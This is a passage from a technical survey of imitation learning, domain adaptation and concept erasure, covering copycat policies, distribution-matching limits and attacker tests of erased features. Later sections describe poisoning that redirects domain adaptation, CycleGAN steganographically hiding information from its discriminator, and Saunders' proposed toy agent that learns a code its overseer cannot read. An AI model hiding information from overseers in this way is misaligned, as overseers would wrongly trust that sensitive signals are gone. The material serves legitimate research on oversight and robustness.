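| Two frames | 1,750 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
| Causal masks | – | 145 | – | −68 | 474 | 714 |
| Bottleneck only | 2,030 | 473 | 638 | −70 | 962 | 1,260 |
| Bottleneck and plain adversary | 1,629 | 322 | 607 | −55 | 1,310 | 795 |
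| Target-conditioned adversary only | 1,970 | 683 | 696 | −57 | 929 | 1,260 |
| Full method | 2,150 | 1,086 | 671 | −54 | 1,296 | 1,250 |

The full method beat both kinds of ordinary cloning on every task. Replacing its adversary with the plain one gave slightly worse results than ordinary two-frame cloning on the ant and the half cheetah, which fits the argument that complete erasure removes too much. On the reacher and the walker, the choice of adversary made no real difference. The bottleneck alone accounts for much of the gain on several tasks, and using it doesn't require identifying the misleading cue. On the humanoid, every method earned less than 15% of the expert's reward.

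A further test on the hopper supports the explanation. The researchers trained a new network to recover the previous action from the next action and the policy's features. Its error was 0.4 with features from ordinary cloning, 6.0 with features from the target-conditioned adversary, and 5.0 with the next action alone. The adversary had therefore removed nearly all the excess information about the previous action.

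In all six tasks, the full method earned more reward than ordinary two-frame cloning, even though it predicted held-out expert actions less accurately. Choosing between the two by validation error would therefore have selected the worse policy.

### Measuring the leak directly

Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, define the leak as the information that the features e give about the previous action once the next one is known:

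I(aₜ₋₁; e | aₜ) = H(aₜ₋₁ | aₜ) − H(aₜ₋₁ | e, aₜ),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. In the traffic-light example, the first term is 0.47 bits. Features that contain only the light leave this uncertainty unchanged, so the leak is zero. Features that contain the previous action remove it, so the leak is 0.47 bits.

Wen and colleagues' adversary estimates the second term from its own errors, so a weak adversary underestimates the leak. Seo and colleagues' method, *past-action leakage regularization* (PALR), penalises a statistic computed directly from each batch of examples, without an adversary. The statistic roughly measures whether, among examples with similar next actions, those with similar features also had similar previous actions.

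The table compares the methods on four of the same robots and a simulated driving task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task and number of frames | Ordinary cloning | Wen and colleagues | PALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
| Hopper, 4 | 47.7 | 36.9 | 58.4 |
| Walker, 2 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| Walker, 4 | 63.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| Half cheetah, 2 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| Half cheetah, 4 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 79.1 |
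| Ant, 2 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| Ant, 4 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| Driving, 3 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

The target-conditioned adversary did worse than ordinary cloning in four of the nine settings, including both hopper settings, although one of its largest gains in the original experiments was on the hopper. Seo and colleagues found that it hadn't reduced the leak on the four-frame hopper, at least by the statistic that PALR minimises. The two teams used different demonstrations, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest the adversary is hard to train reliably.

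PALR's lead also has the caveat that Seo and colleagues chose the strength of each method's penalty by its score in the task itself, which developers who have only recordings can't do. The penalty with the smallest leak didn't always have the best score.

Another approach reweights the demonstrations. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) gives extra weight to moments when the expert's action is hard to predict from earlier actions. If the step when the traffic light changes had a weight of 99, copying the previous action would be wrong for half the total weight instead of 1%. In Seo and colleagues' tests, this method beat ordinary cloning in only two of the nine settings.

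### The same past with a new destination

In most recorded driving, the recent past largely determines what comes next, so a planner can score well on recordings by copying the recent past. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, kept the past the same and changed the destination. They searched the road map in 3,888 recorded scenes for other places the car could reach by turning, changing lane or going straight, which gave about 9,100 test cases.

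A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the new cases. The planner predicts six possible paths, and always following the one that ended nearest the destination raised its success rate in the new cases to 31%. Adding reinforcement learning raised that rate to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% of cases and driving off the road rose from 9% to 27%.

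The fall from 51% to 21% is a poor measure of copying because the imitation planner doesn't receive the destination as an input. Even a planner with a perfect model of traffic would fail without that input. The version with reinforcement learning does receive the destination, which may explain part of its advantage.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Developers can also leave the observations alone and collect better ones. *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), works as follows:

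1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the observations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each case.
4. Add these cases to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

In step 2 the expert may take some of the actions. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the acting policy as a mixture, βπ* + (1 − β)π̂, where π* is the expert, π̂ is the learner and β is the expert's share.

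Suppose the copycat car sits at a green light for 30 steps. The expert labels every one of them "drive", while the previous action is always "brake". Adding these cases to the original 100 reduces the accuracy of copying from 99% to 76%, while a policy that responds to the light is still right every time. Copying no longer fits the data well, and nobody has had to hide the previous action or even identify it as the problem. Like counterfactual oversight, DAgger draws its labelled cases from the learner's own operation.

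In Wen and colleagues' experiments, DAgger with 100 queries to the expert did about as well as their full method on most tasks. With 1,000 queries, it earned a reward of 2,170 on the walker, compared with 1,296 for the full method. On the humanoid, even 500,000 queries brought the reward to only 812. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed tens of thousands of queries to overcome the planted cue on the hopper. With DAgger, the learner also has to make mistakes before the expert can correct them, which is unacceptable on a public road if the mistake is failing to brake.

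DAgger doesn't always stop a policy from copying its previous command. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a simulated drone to fly through forests using about 5.5 million frames from an expert program. The cloned policy was typically off by 0.02 metres per second on held-out frames, but it failed all 60 missions. One round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21%. A second round lowered it to 13%, and none of four variants of a third round did better than 16%. These policies still copied their last command when given the expert's frames. Lee trained only one policy per variant, so the differences between rounds may be partly due to chance.

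### Someone has to name the cue

The target-conditioned adversary and PALR both need a recorded value for what they hide. The previous action is easy to record, but developers may not think of every other cue that reveals it. Lee found that the drone's commands followed the last command it had received. Swapping that input for one from another frame changed the drone's output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead, which reveals nearly the same thing. A drone needs to know its velocity, so withholding that as well would cause another problem.

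Statistics from the demonstrations don't reliably identify the cue either. In one of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the planted cue shared 0.65. Once the researchers accounted for the previous state and action, all three shared less than 0.03 bits. An experiment can separate the cue from the real causes, for instance by switching on the dashboard light and seeing whether the expert brakes.

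Methods that don't require a named cue therefore need some other source of evidence. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies de Haan and colleagues' search to a newer kind of robot policy, again choosing the mask by its reward. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither rewards nor further questions to the expert. It does need features that are already separate, and developers have to be able to set the system's starting state. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a real cause, and reports tests on two simple control tasks.

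Another method, Cupid, traces failures to the demonstrations that caused them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. Sideways pulls were more common against a white background in training, so the robot often pulled sideways when the background was white, even when a book lay on top, and the upper book fell. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised success from 44% to 84%.

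Developers could instead specify what the policy should remember. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) first tried this by adding a training objective. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and the extra objective trained its features to represent how many buttons it had pressed. This made the count more accurate on held-out demonstrations. But when the robot acted for itself, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can produce, so even features trained to represent the right quantity may depend on a shortcut.

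They then replaced the full history with a few *keyframes*, such as the moments when the robot pressed a button. A vision-language model picks these out using a rule that the developers write. If a robot fumbles with the spoon while adding sugar to coffee, its video looks very different from the expert's, but the keyframes still show each spoonful going in. On four real tasks, the success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's. Developers no longer have to identify what might mislead the robot, but their rule must cover everything it needs to remember. For example, a rule that records only spoonfuls of sugar would miss somebody swapping the cup.

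## What is lost when the two distributions match

A filter can remove every difference a discriminator could detect and still leave a system unsafe. The discriminator receives only the observations, not the right answers, so it can't detect a change in those answers.

### Twenty times the harm with a perfect match

Suppose the mix of packs on a pharmacy's shelves is the same in March and September 2026. In both months, 1% of packs are stamped with a date before March 2026, 19% with a date from March to August 2026, and 80% with a later one. Each pack expires at the end of its stamped month. A filter blanks out today's date, so the cases from the two months have the same distribution. The best discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 for all of them.

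A policy that always dispenses hands out an expired pack in 1% of cases in March and 20% in September. The faulty rule from earlier, which dispenses any pack stamped March 2026 or later, makes no mistakes in March but hands out an expired pack in 19% of cases in September. A rule that was safe in September would have to refuse those packs, but they were still in date in March, so training would penalise refusing them. If the assistant could see today's date, it could compare it with the date on the pack and be right every time.

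The density-ratio bound gives no protection here, even though every density ratio is 1, because the filter hides today's date. A pack stamped June 2026 is safe in March and expired in September, so the same observation carries a different risk in each month.

### What has to stay the same

Let z be a filtered observation, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in deployment. Let r_train(z) and r_deploy(z) be the probabilities that the policy's response to z is wrong. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, split the deployment error into three parts:

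deployment error = training error + Σ q(z) [r_deploy(z) − r_train(z)] + Σ [q(z) − p(z)] r_train(z).

A perfect match makes the last sum zero but doesn't directly affect the one before it. For the policy that always dispenses, the three parts are 1%, 19% and 0%.

A match therefore guarantees that every policy's error rate carries over only if the right response to each z has the same probabilities in training and deployment. Covariate shift in the original observations doesn't ensure this. A filtered observation stands for every original x that the filter turns into it, so

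P_deploy(y | z) = Σ q(x) P(y | x) / Σ q(x),

where y is the right response and both sums run over those originals. The training version has p(x) in place of q(x). Even if P(y | x) never changes, the mix of originals behind z can. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that the two versions are certain to agree for any p and q only if the filter is *invertible*, meaning that its output always determines the original.

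### When the right answers change in frequency

Label shift makes some error unavoidable once the filtered observations have the same distribution in training and deployment. This happens, for example, when the right answer is "yes" in 50% of training cases and 90% of deployment cases.

1. The policy receives the same mix of inputs in both settings, so it answers "yes" equally often in both. Call this rate a.
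2. In training, the policy must be wrong in at least |a − 0.5| of cases, because each wrong answer moves its "yes" rate away from the true rate by at most one case.
3. In deployment, for the same reason, it must be wrong in at least |0.9 − a| of cases.
4. Whatever a is, these two quantities add up to at least 0.4.

A policy with no training errors is therefore wrong in at least 40% of deployment cases. A policy can get below 40% only by making errors in training. The argument depends only on the inputs that reach the policy, so it applies equally to masks, rewritten images and learned features, and to separate filters for training and deployment. If the match is imperfect and the total variation distance between the filtered distributions is t, the two "yes" rates can differ by up to t, and the minimum deployment error rate for a policy with no training errors falls to 0.4 − t.

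Wu and colleagues prove this limit for the case with no training errors and test it on artificial data with these proportions. Ordinary training reached 89.4% accuracy in deployment, while DANN, the domain-adversarial method, reached 59.1%, just under the 60% limit.

They found a similar effect with handwritten digits. The training set contained all ten digits equally often, and the deployment set contained only five of them. If the two distributions match perfectly, a network with no training errors can reach only about 50% accuracy in deployment. When the networks learned from the MNIST collection and classified the digits 0–4 from another collection, USPS, accuracy was 74.3% with ordinary training and 50.0% with DANN. For the digits 5–9, it was 59.5% with ordinary training and 28.2% with DANN. When deployment included all ten digits, DANN raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.5%.

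### The information-theoretic limit

Zhao and colleagues had a more general aim, a limit in terms of the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

They give its range as 0 to 1, which corresponds to logarithms in base 2. Its square root, d_JS, is a distance. Their theorem for yes-or-no questions is

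training error + deployment error ≥ ½ [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]²,

provided that the distance between the two label distributions is at least as large as the distance between the two feature distributions. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend it to any number of classes.

D_JS is 0.147 for proportions of 50% and 90%. With a perfect match, the theorem therefore implies that the two errors add up to at least 7.3%, while the elementary argument implies at least 40%. The theorem's bound is much lower because the divergence between two similar proportions grows roughly with the square of their difference. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the bound would be only 5.1%.

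This version is useful because a discriminator can estimate the features' divergence. If the pool contains equal numbers of training and deployment cases, D_JS equals 1 minus the best discriminator's average loss in bits. A weak discriminator underestimates the divergence, which makes the limit look stricter than it is.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the training images of the digits 0–4. DANN's deployment accuracy had already fallen during training on the original data, and the fall was more pronounced after the removal, as their theorem predicts.

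### Failure without label shift

Matching the two distributions can be unsafe even when the label proportions are equal. In Zhao and colleagues' example of an encoder that makes every label conflict, half of the correct labels were 1 in both training and deployment. Both limits are therefore zero, but a predictor with no training errors was wrong about every deployment case.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, prove a lower limit that covers such cases. Let f_train(z) and f_deploy(z) be the probabilities that the right answer to z is "yes". Let m be the average of |f_train(z) − f_deploy(z)|, taken over the training or the deployment features, whichever gives the larger value. Then

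deployment error ≥ m − training error − Σ |p(z) − q(z)|.

A corresponding upper limit shows that the deployment error is exactly m when the match is perfect and there are no training errors. For the pharmacy's faulty rule, m is 19% because the right answer has changed for packs stamped from March to August. DANN's objective rewards low training error and a close match, but neither determines m.

Mehra and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of points in two dimensions and an encoder that reduces each point to one number. In the first example, the best encoder also gives perfect deployment accuracy. In the second, the deployment labels are swapped, but the learner never sees them, so it chooses the same encoder and misclassifies every deployment point. In the third, two encoders score equally well in training, but one leads to few deployment errors and the other to many. The learner cannot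 tell from its data which is better.

### Misleading the match with a few labels

If the available data leaves the choice of encoder open, an attacker could influence that choice. Mehra and colleagues added mislabelled images to the training set, up to 10% of the number of deployment images. They labelled each digit as the next one up, so a 2 was labelled as a 3. The table shows DANN's deployment accuracy.

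| Training and deployment sets | No poisoned images | Mislabelled training-style images | Mislabelled deployment-style images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 92.2% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| USPS to MNIST | 92.7% | 92.1% | 5.8% |
| House numbers to MNIST | 78.1% | 70.3% | 1.5% |
| MNIST to MNIST on photographs | 76.2% | 70.0% | 0.5% |

Mislabelled images in the training style did little damage because correctly labelled ones far outnumbered them, but those in the deployment style were not outnumbered in this way. To classify a USPS-style 2 as a 3, the encoder has to give it features like those of the training set's 3s. The unlabelled 2s look similar, so they get those features too. If this happens to every digit, the training and deployment features can still match closely even though nearly every classification is wrong.

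The poisoned images can also be hard to recognise. In a second attack, the researchers left the original training set intact and added mislabelled images, each a blend of a training image and a faint deployment image. Blends with only 5% of the deployment image lowered DANN's accuracy on the last task in the table from 76.2% to 27.4%, though results varied widely between runs.

These experiments show that a small number of wrong labels can redirect the match, but they don't isolate the effect of matching. The main results don't include an ordinary network trained on the same poisoned data, which might also have learned the wrong labels for deployment-style images. The attack was weaker on Office-31, where networks started from features learned on a much larger collection. When DANN learned from Amazon's pictures and classified those from the SLR camera, the attack lowered its accuracy from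 84.1% to 59.8%.

### Support and invertibility

Johansson and colleagues give an example that needs only a mask. Each observation is a point in a square, described by its horizontal and vertical positions. Training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, and deployment points lie in the other two. The right answer is "yes" for every point in the upper half.

A filter could hide either the horizontal or the vertical position. Each is spread evenly across its range in both training and deployment, so the filtered distributions match perfectly whichever one is hidden. Each also predicts the training labels perfectly, since every training point in the upper half is on the left. In deployment, a policy that uses the vertical position is always right, while one that uses the horizontal position is always wrong. A working filter exists, but no method can identify it without deployment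 labels or further assumptions.

Engineers can still separate the part of the risk they can measure from the part they can't. The *support* of a distribution is the set of observations that can occur under it. Johansson and colleagues' upper limit on the deployment error adds up:

- the training error, with each filtered observation weighted by its density ratio wherever training data is common enough,
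- the *support gap*, which is the extra probability that deployment gives to observations that are too rare in training, and
- the *excess target information loss*, which is the sum Σ q(z) [r_deploy(z) − r_train(z)] from Wu and colleagues' formula.

Engineers can estimate the weighted error and the support gap without deployment labels, but not the information loss. In the pharmacy, the support gap is 100% before filtering, because the March data contains no September dates, and the information loss is zero. After the filter hides today's date, the support gap is zero, so engineers no longer have that warning, and the information loss for a policy that always dispenses is 19 percentage points.

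An invertible filter has no information loss, but it leaves the support gap unchanged. Johansson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which training penalises the encoder if a decoder can't reconstruct the original observation from its features. They conjecture that features closer to invertible will tend to have a smaller information loss.

The decoder should be the same for training and deployment. Zhao and colleagues' encoder turns both −0.3 from training and 1.7 from deployment into 0.7. A shared decoder couldn't recover both numbers from 0.7, so checking its output would reveal the error. Separate decoders could recover both and leave the error undetected, much as CycleGAN can move a cup to the wrong side and back.

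The features can also retain information that the policy doesn't use correctly. Johansson and colleagues trained DANN with all ten digits in the training set, and its accuracy fell steadily as they removed more digits from deployment. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on deployment labels. This predictor did almost as well as a network trained entirely on deployment data. The features still distinguished the digits, but the relation between features and digits that DANN had learned in training no longer held in deployment.

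### Matching within each class

One remedy is to match the features separately for each right answer. *Generalized label shift*, the condition that Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose, requires

P_train(z | y) = P_deploy(z | y) for every y.

The features of "yes" cases must have the same distribution in training and deployment, and so must those of "no" cases, but the share of "yes" cases can change, for example from 50% to 90%. A perfect classifier's answers meet this condition. If the features meet it, the training and deployment error rates add up to at most twice the higher of the two classes' training error rates. If that rate is 2%, the total is at most 4%.

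Developers can't check the condition directly without deployment labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each training case by w_y, its label's frequency in deployment divided by that label's frequency in training. They then match the deployment features to the weighted training features. They estimate the weights from the classifier's known mistakes.

Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of "yes" cases and 80% of "no" cases in a balanced training set, and answers "yes" to 83% of deployment cases. Its "yes" and "no" answers in deployment then give two equations:

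0.45 w_yes + 0.10 w_no = 0.83
0.05 w_yes + 0.40 w_no = 0.17.

The solution is w_yes = 1.8 and w_no = 0.2, which correspond to 90% "yes" cases and 10% "no" cases in deployment. Matching the weighted features no longer forces any errors.

The method, IWDAN, updates the weights as it trains the network. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested it on standard image collections and on unbalanced versions with only 30% of the training images from half of the classes. VisDA tests whether networks trained on synthetic images can classify real ones. The table shows average accuracy in deployment.

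| Data | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN with the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, unbalanced | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, unbalanced | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, unbalanced | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On the unbalanced digits, weighting only the discriminator's loss produced almost all of the improvement. IWDAN also beat DANN on all 100 additional digit tasks with different mixtures of classes. These figures are optimistic for every method because the researchers reported the best deployment accuracy at any point in training, and a developer without deployment labels couldn't identify that point.

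Weighting can also leave an earlier mistake in place. Suppose an encoder has already matched the unweighted features perfectly and the classifier makes no training errors. If half the training cases are "yes", the classifier predicts "yes" for half the cases in both settings, so the equations return weights of 1 even if the true share in deployment is 90%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a good match keeps the weights stable, but they don't prove that the weights are correct. They also prove that matching the weighted features is enough if each class occupies its own region of the feature space in both settings. That assumption already implies that a single classifier could be right every time.

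Generalized label shift doesn't cover the pharmacy example with the hidden date. In March, every expired pack has a date before March 2026, while in September 95% of expired packs have a later one. The faulty rule answers "refuse" for 1% of packs in both months, so the estimated weights would again be 1, although the true weight for expired packs is 20.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) connects the choice of what to match with the direction of cause and effect. Label shift is a natural assumption when the label causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms. In the pharmacy, however, the dates determine the right answer.

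Matching within classes can also use the network's own predictions as deployment labels. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) does this for counting tasks, so that matching preserves real differences in density between the two settings. Its analysis allows for wrong predictions. Reducing the differences within each group doesn't by itself guarantee a lower deployment error.

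*RLSbench* (2023), a broader comparison, tested adaptation methods when label proportions could change and the appearance of each class could also change somewhat. Popular methods often helped when label proportions stayed the same, but did worse than ordinary training when they changed severely. Specialised methods designed for this kind of shift, including one that uses class weights, often failed to beat ordinary training.

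Two simpler corrections worked better. The first balanced the classes during training, using predicted labels for the deployment cases. The second then adjusted the final classifier to the estimated deployment proportions. With both corrections, existing methods significantly outperformed ordinary training.

### Partial alignment

Wu and colleagues relax the match itself. Their method penalises features only where they are much more common in deployment than in training, and allows

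q(z)/p(z) ≤ 1 + β.

The method does not penalize training features that never occur in deployment. If "yes" cases rise from 50% in training to 90% in deployment, the ratio of deployment to training frequency for their features has to reach at least 1.8, so β must be at least 0.8. One version of the method sorts each batch of training cases by how much they resemble deployment and matches the deployment features only to the top fraction 1/(1 + β), which is the top fifth when β = 4.

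On the artificial data, this version reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for DANN. On the USPS digits 0–4, it reached 81.0% with β = 4, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training and 50.0% for DANN. On the digits 5–9, it reached 60.8%, barely better than the 59.5% for ordinary training. Relaxing the match can reduce accuracy when there is no label shift. In the test from USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, DANN reached 81.9%, while another relaxed version with β = 4 reached 58.5%.

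Christiano's censor works under a similar one-sided limit, a density ratio of at most 99 (β = 98), so it can preserve large differences in how often each answer is right. But the looser limit, like an exact match, doesn't ensure that the right answer to each filtered observation stays the same.

Wu and colleagues prove that the deployment error can reach zero under the additional assumption that every group of similar deployment cases with the same label overlaps with the training data and the encoder does not separate cases connected by small steps. For example, the training set might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the deployment set medium-sized and large ones. The medium-sized animals connect the large ones to training examples with the right label. In the pharmacy, no September case overlaps with the March cases, so nothing prevents the encoder from treating an expired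 pack like one that was in date.

### A few labels from deployment

Deployment labels give direct evidence about what the other methods must assume. In Johansson and colleagues' example, a single labelled deployment point is enough to choose between the two masks, because one of the policies is always right and the other always wrong. In the pharmacy, checking 14 random September cases would have a 96% chance of finding at least one expired pack, even though no discriminator could detect a shift.

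Ruling out smaller risks takes more labels. If about 300 random cases contain no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. But 300 cases are far too few to rule out a rare but serious mistake.

Labels also go out of date. Labels made in September 2026 would teach an assistant that can't see today's date to refuse every pack stamped with an expiry date before that month. In October, it would start dispensing expired packs again, because it would still accept those stamped September 2026.

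## Testing whether the information is gone

The limits on matched distributions apply only if the distributions actually match. Developers usually infer a match when a discriminator fails to tell them apart, but this shows only that one classifier failed at one point in training. A policy that receives the same filtered observations may still be able to tell training from deployment.

### Why a fresh classifier can succeed

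In adversarial training, the encoder keeps changing the features while the discriminator learns from them. Suppose one feature is +1 for every training observation and −1 for every deployment observation. Once the discriminator learns that +1 means training, the encoder swaps the signs, and the discriminator is wrong about every observation until it learns the new rule. The encoder then swaps the signs again. Over many rounds the discriminator is right about half the time, even though the feature always reveals each observation's origin. Once engineers freeze the encoder, the signs stop changing and a new classifier can learn the rule easily.

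Researchers train a classifier, called an *attacker*, to recover the information from the frozen output. If the attacker succeeds on new data, the information is still there. It may still be there even if the attacker fails, because a different attacker might succeed.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. They trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet's deleted emojis had been positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race from the encoder's features. The method was DANN's, with race in place of the observation's origin. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording. Each group wrote half of the tweets, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

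After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% in another test on tweets not used in the adversarial training. An attacker reached 64.5% on an encoder trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed some of the information about race but left much of it.

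They also tried to strengthen the adversary. The table shows the attacker's accuracy for race, and for gender and age, where the encoder had to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

| Adversary during training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, with 300 hidden units | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, with 8,000 hidden units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
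| One, with 1.5 times the weight | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Two | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Five | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Differences of about a point may be due to chance, since the attackers' test set had only 10,000 tweets. Five adversaries gave the best result in each column, but accuracy on the emoji task fell from 67.4% to 63.8%. With ten, the encoder couldn't learn its task. A single adversary with three times the usual weight left race easier to recover, at 60.2%.

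Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder and adversary had at least removed race from the tweets they trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was between 58% and 64%, so the information had survived in the training data too. When nearly every attacker identified a writer's race correctly, the tweet tended to contain rarer words. The researchers suggest that training had adjusted those words' features too seldom to hide what they revealed. A filter could miss a rare sign of deployment for the same reason.

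### Dots on a roof

Image translators can hide information where neither a person nor a discriminator notices it. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017). One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the right places when the second generator turned the map back into a photograph.

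The researchers found the hidden signal in three ways:

- They amplified the local contrast in the map, which revealed fine variation in areas that looked blank. A real map had no such signal.
- They added faint random noise. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine detail.
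- They saved the map as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards some fine detail. This destroyed the reconstruction.

Cycle consistency rewards this hiding because many photographs correspond to the same map. A faithful map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, which the second generator needs to reconstruct the photograph. Drawing the dots openly would make it easier for the discriminator to reject the map. A faint pattern keeps both losses low, and because the generators train together, the second can become more sensitive to the first's patterns. Chu and colleagues found that they could make almost any map yield a chosen photograph by changing it imperceptibly, and that the necessary change shrank during training.

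A translated photograph in the pharmacy could likewise show a blank where today's date had been and still carry the date in its texture. The assistant receives every pixel, so it could learn to read the date from that texture. Rao and colleagues gave this possibility as one reason for adding Q-values to CycleGAN. Adding noise to the finished images might destroy the pattern, but if engineers add noise during training, the generators may learn a pattern that survives it.

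### A code that the overseer lacks

In a CycleGAN, the second generator learns to decode information hidden by the first. Saunders suggests deliberately creating the same situation to study oversight. His toy model is a proposed experiment, not a result.

The agent is rewarded for censoring a representation to hide a sensitive variable from its overseer, and also for keeping the variable readable by its own network. It can calculate how each change to the representation would affect its own network, but it learns only how badly the overseer's predictions failed. Saunders expects it to find a representation that is easy for it to decode and hard for the overseer, though this may depend on how the two objectives are weighted. An overseer who relied on their own classifier's failure would wrongly conclude that the variable was gone.

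The design also includes a possible check, in which an overseer runs the agent's decoder to see how much information remains. The decoder can therefore serve as an explanation of what the agent has done. The agent chooses how much random noise to add to the decoder before handing over a copy, and the experimenter can use that amount to measure the agent's honesty. Outside a toy model, developers may not know that a decoder exists, since the code could be spread through the policy's ordinary weights.

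### What linear erasure guarantees

Some methods replace the contest between networks with a calculation. *LEACE* (2023) introduces *least-squares concept erasure*, which removes a concept such as gender from features in a single step. It relies on an exact condition for classifiers that use only a weighted sum of the features. No such classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average features are the same for every value of the concept. To hide an observation's origin, the condition would be

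E[z | training] = E[z | deployment],

where z is the list of features. The result covers cross-entropy and every other *convex* loss, meaning one for which the average loss over several outputs is never below the loss at their average. A linear classifier's average output for a group is its output at the group's average features. If the groups have the same average, replacing every output with that single value can't increase the expected loss.

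LEACE achieves this with

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ).

Here μ is the average of z, and W rescales the features so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled features vary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that meet the condition, this one changes the features least in average squared distance.

The paper tests LEACE on short biographies, using features from the language model BERT. After erasure, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

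Other classifiers can still distinguish training from deployment observations when the averages are equal. Suppose a feature is 0 for every training observation, and −1 or +1 with equal probability for deployment observations. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the feature unchanged, but a classifier that squares it is always right. Even a cut-off at ½ correctly identifies every training observation and half the deployment observations, or 75% in total. The guarantee doesn't rule out this accuracy because it limits expected convex loss, not accuracy.

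He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information remains in practice. They applied LEACE to features of celebrities' faces from four vision models, covering 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random face with the attribute higher than a random face without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the mathematics requires. On new faces, freshly trained linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the vision model, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

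### When the concept is tied to the task

Erasure can also reduce performance on the task while hiding little of the sensitive attribute. In a study of chest X-rays by He and colleagues, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

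Suppose a linear diagnostic score is higher by d, on average, when the lung has collapsed. Its average is then 0.77d higher for images with a tube, because more of them show a collapsed lung. LEACE requires equal averages, so if d is the same in both groups, images with a tube must score 0.77d lower, on average, than images without one that have the same diagnosis. Collapsed lungs become harder to detect in treated patients, and the score can now be used to help tell which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

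The linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The best attackers still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers scored 0.771, well above chance, so the features still revealed more about tubes than the diagnosis does. Comparing the overall scores would not show this, because predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone gives 0.886.

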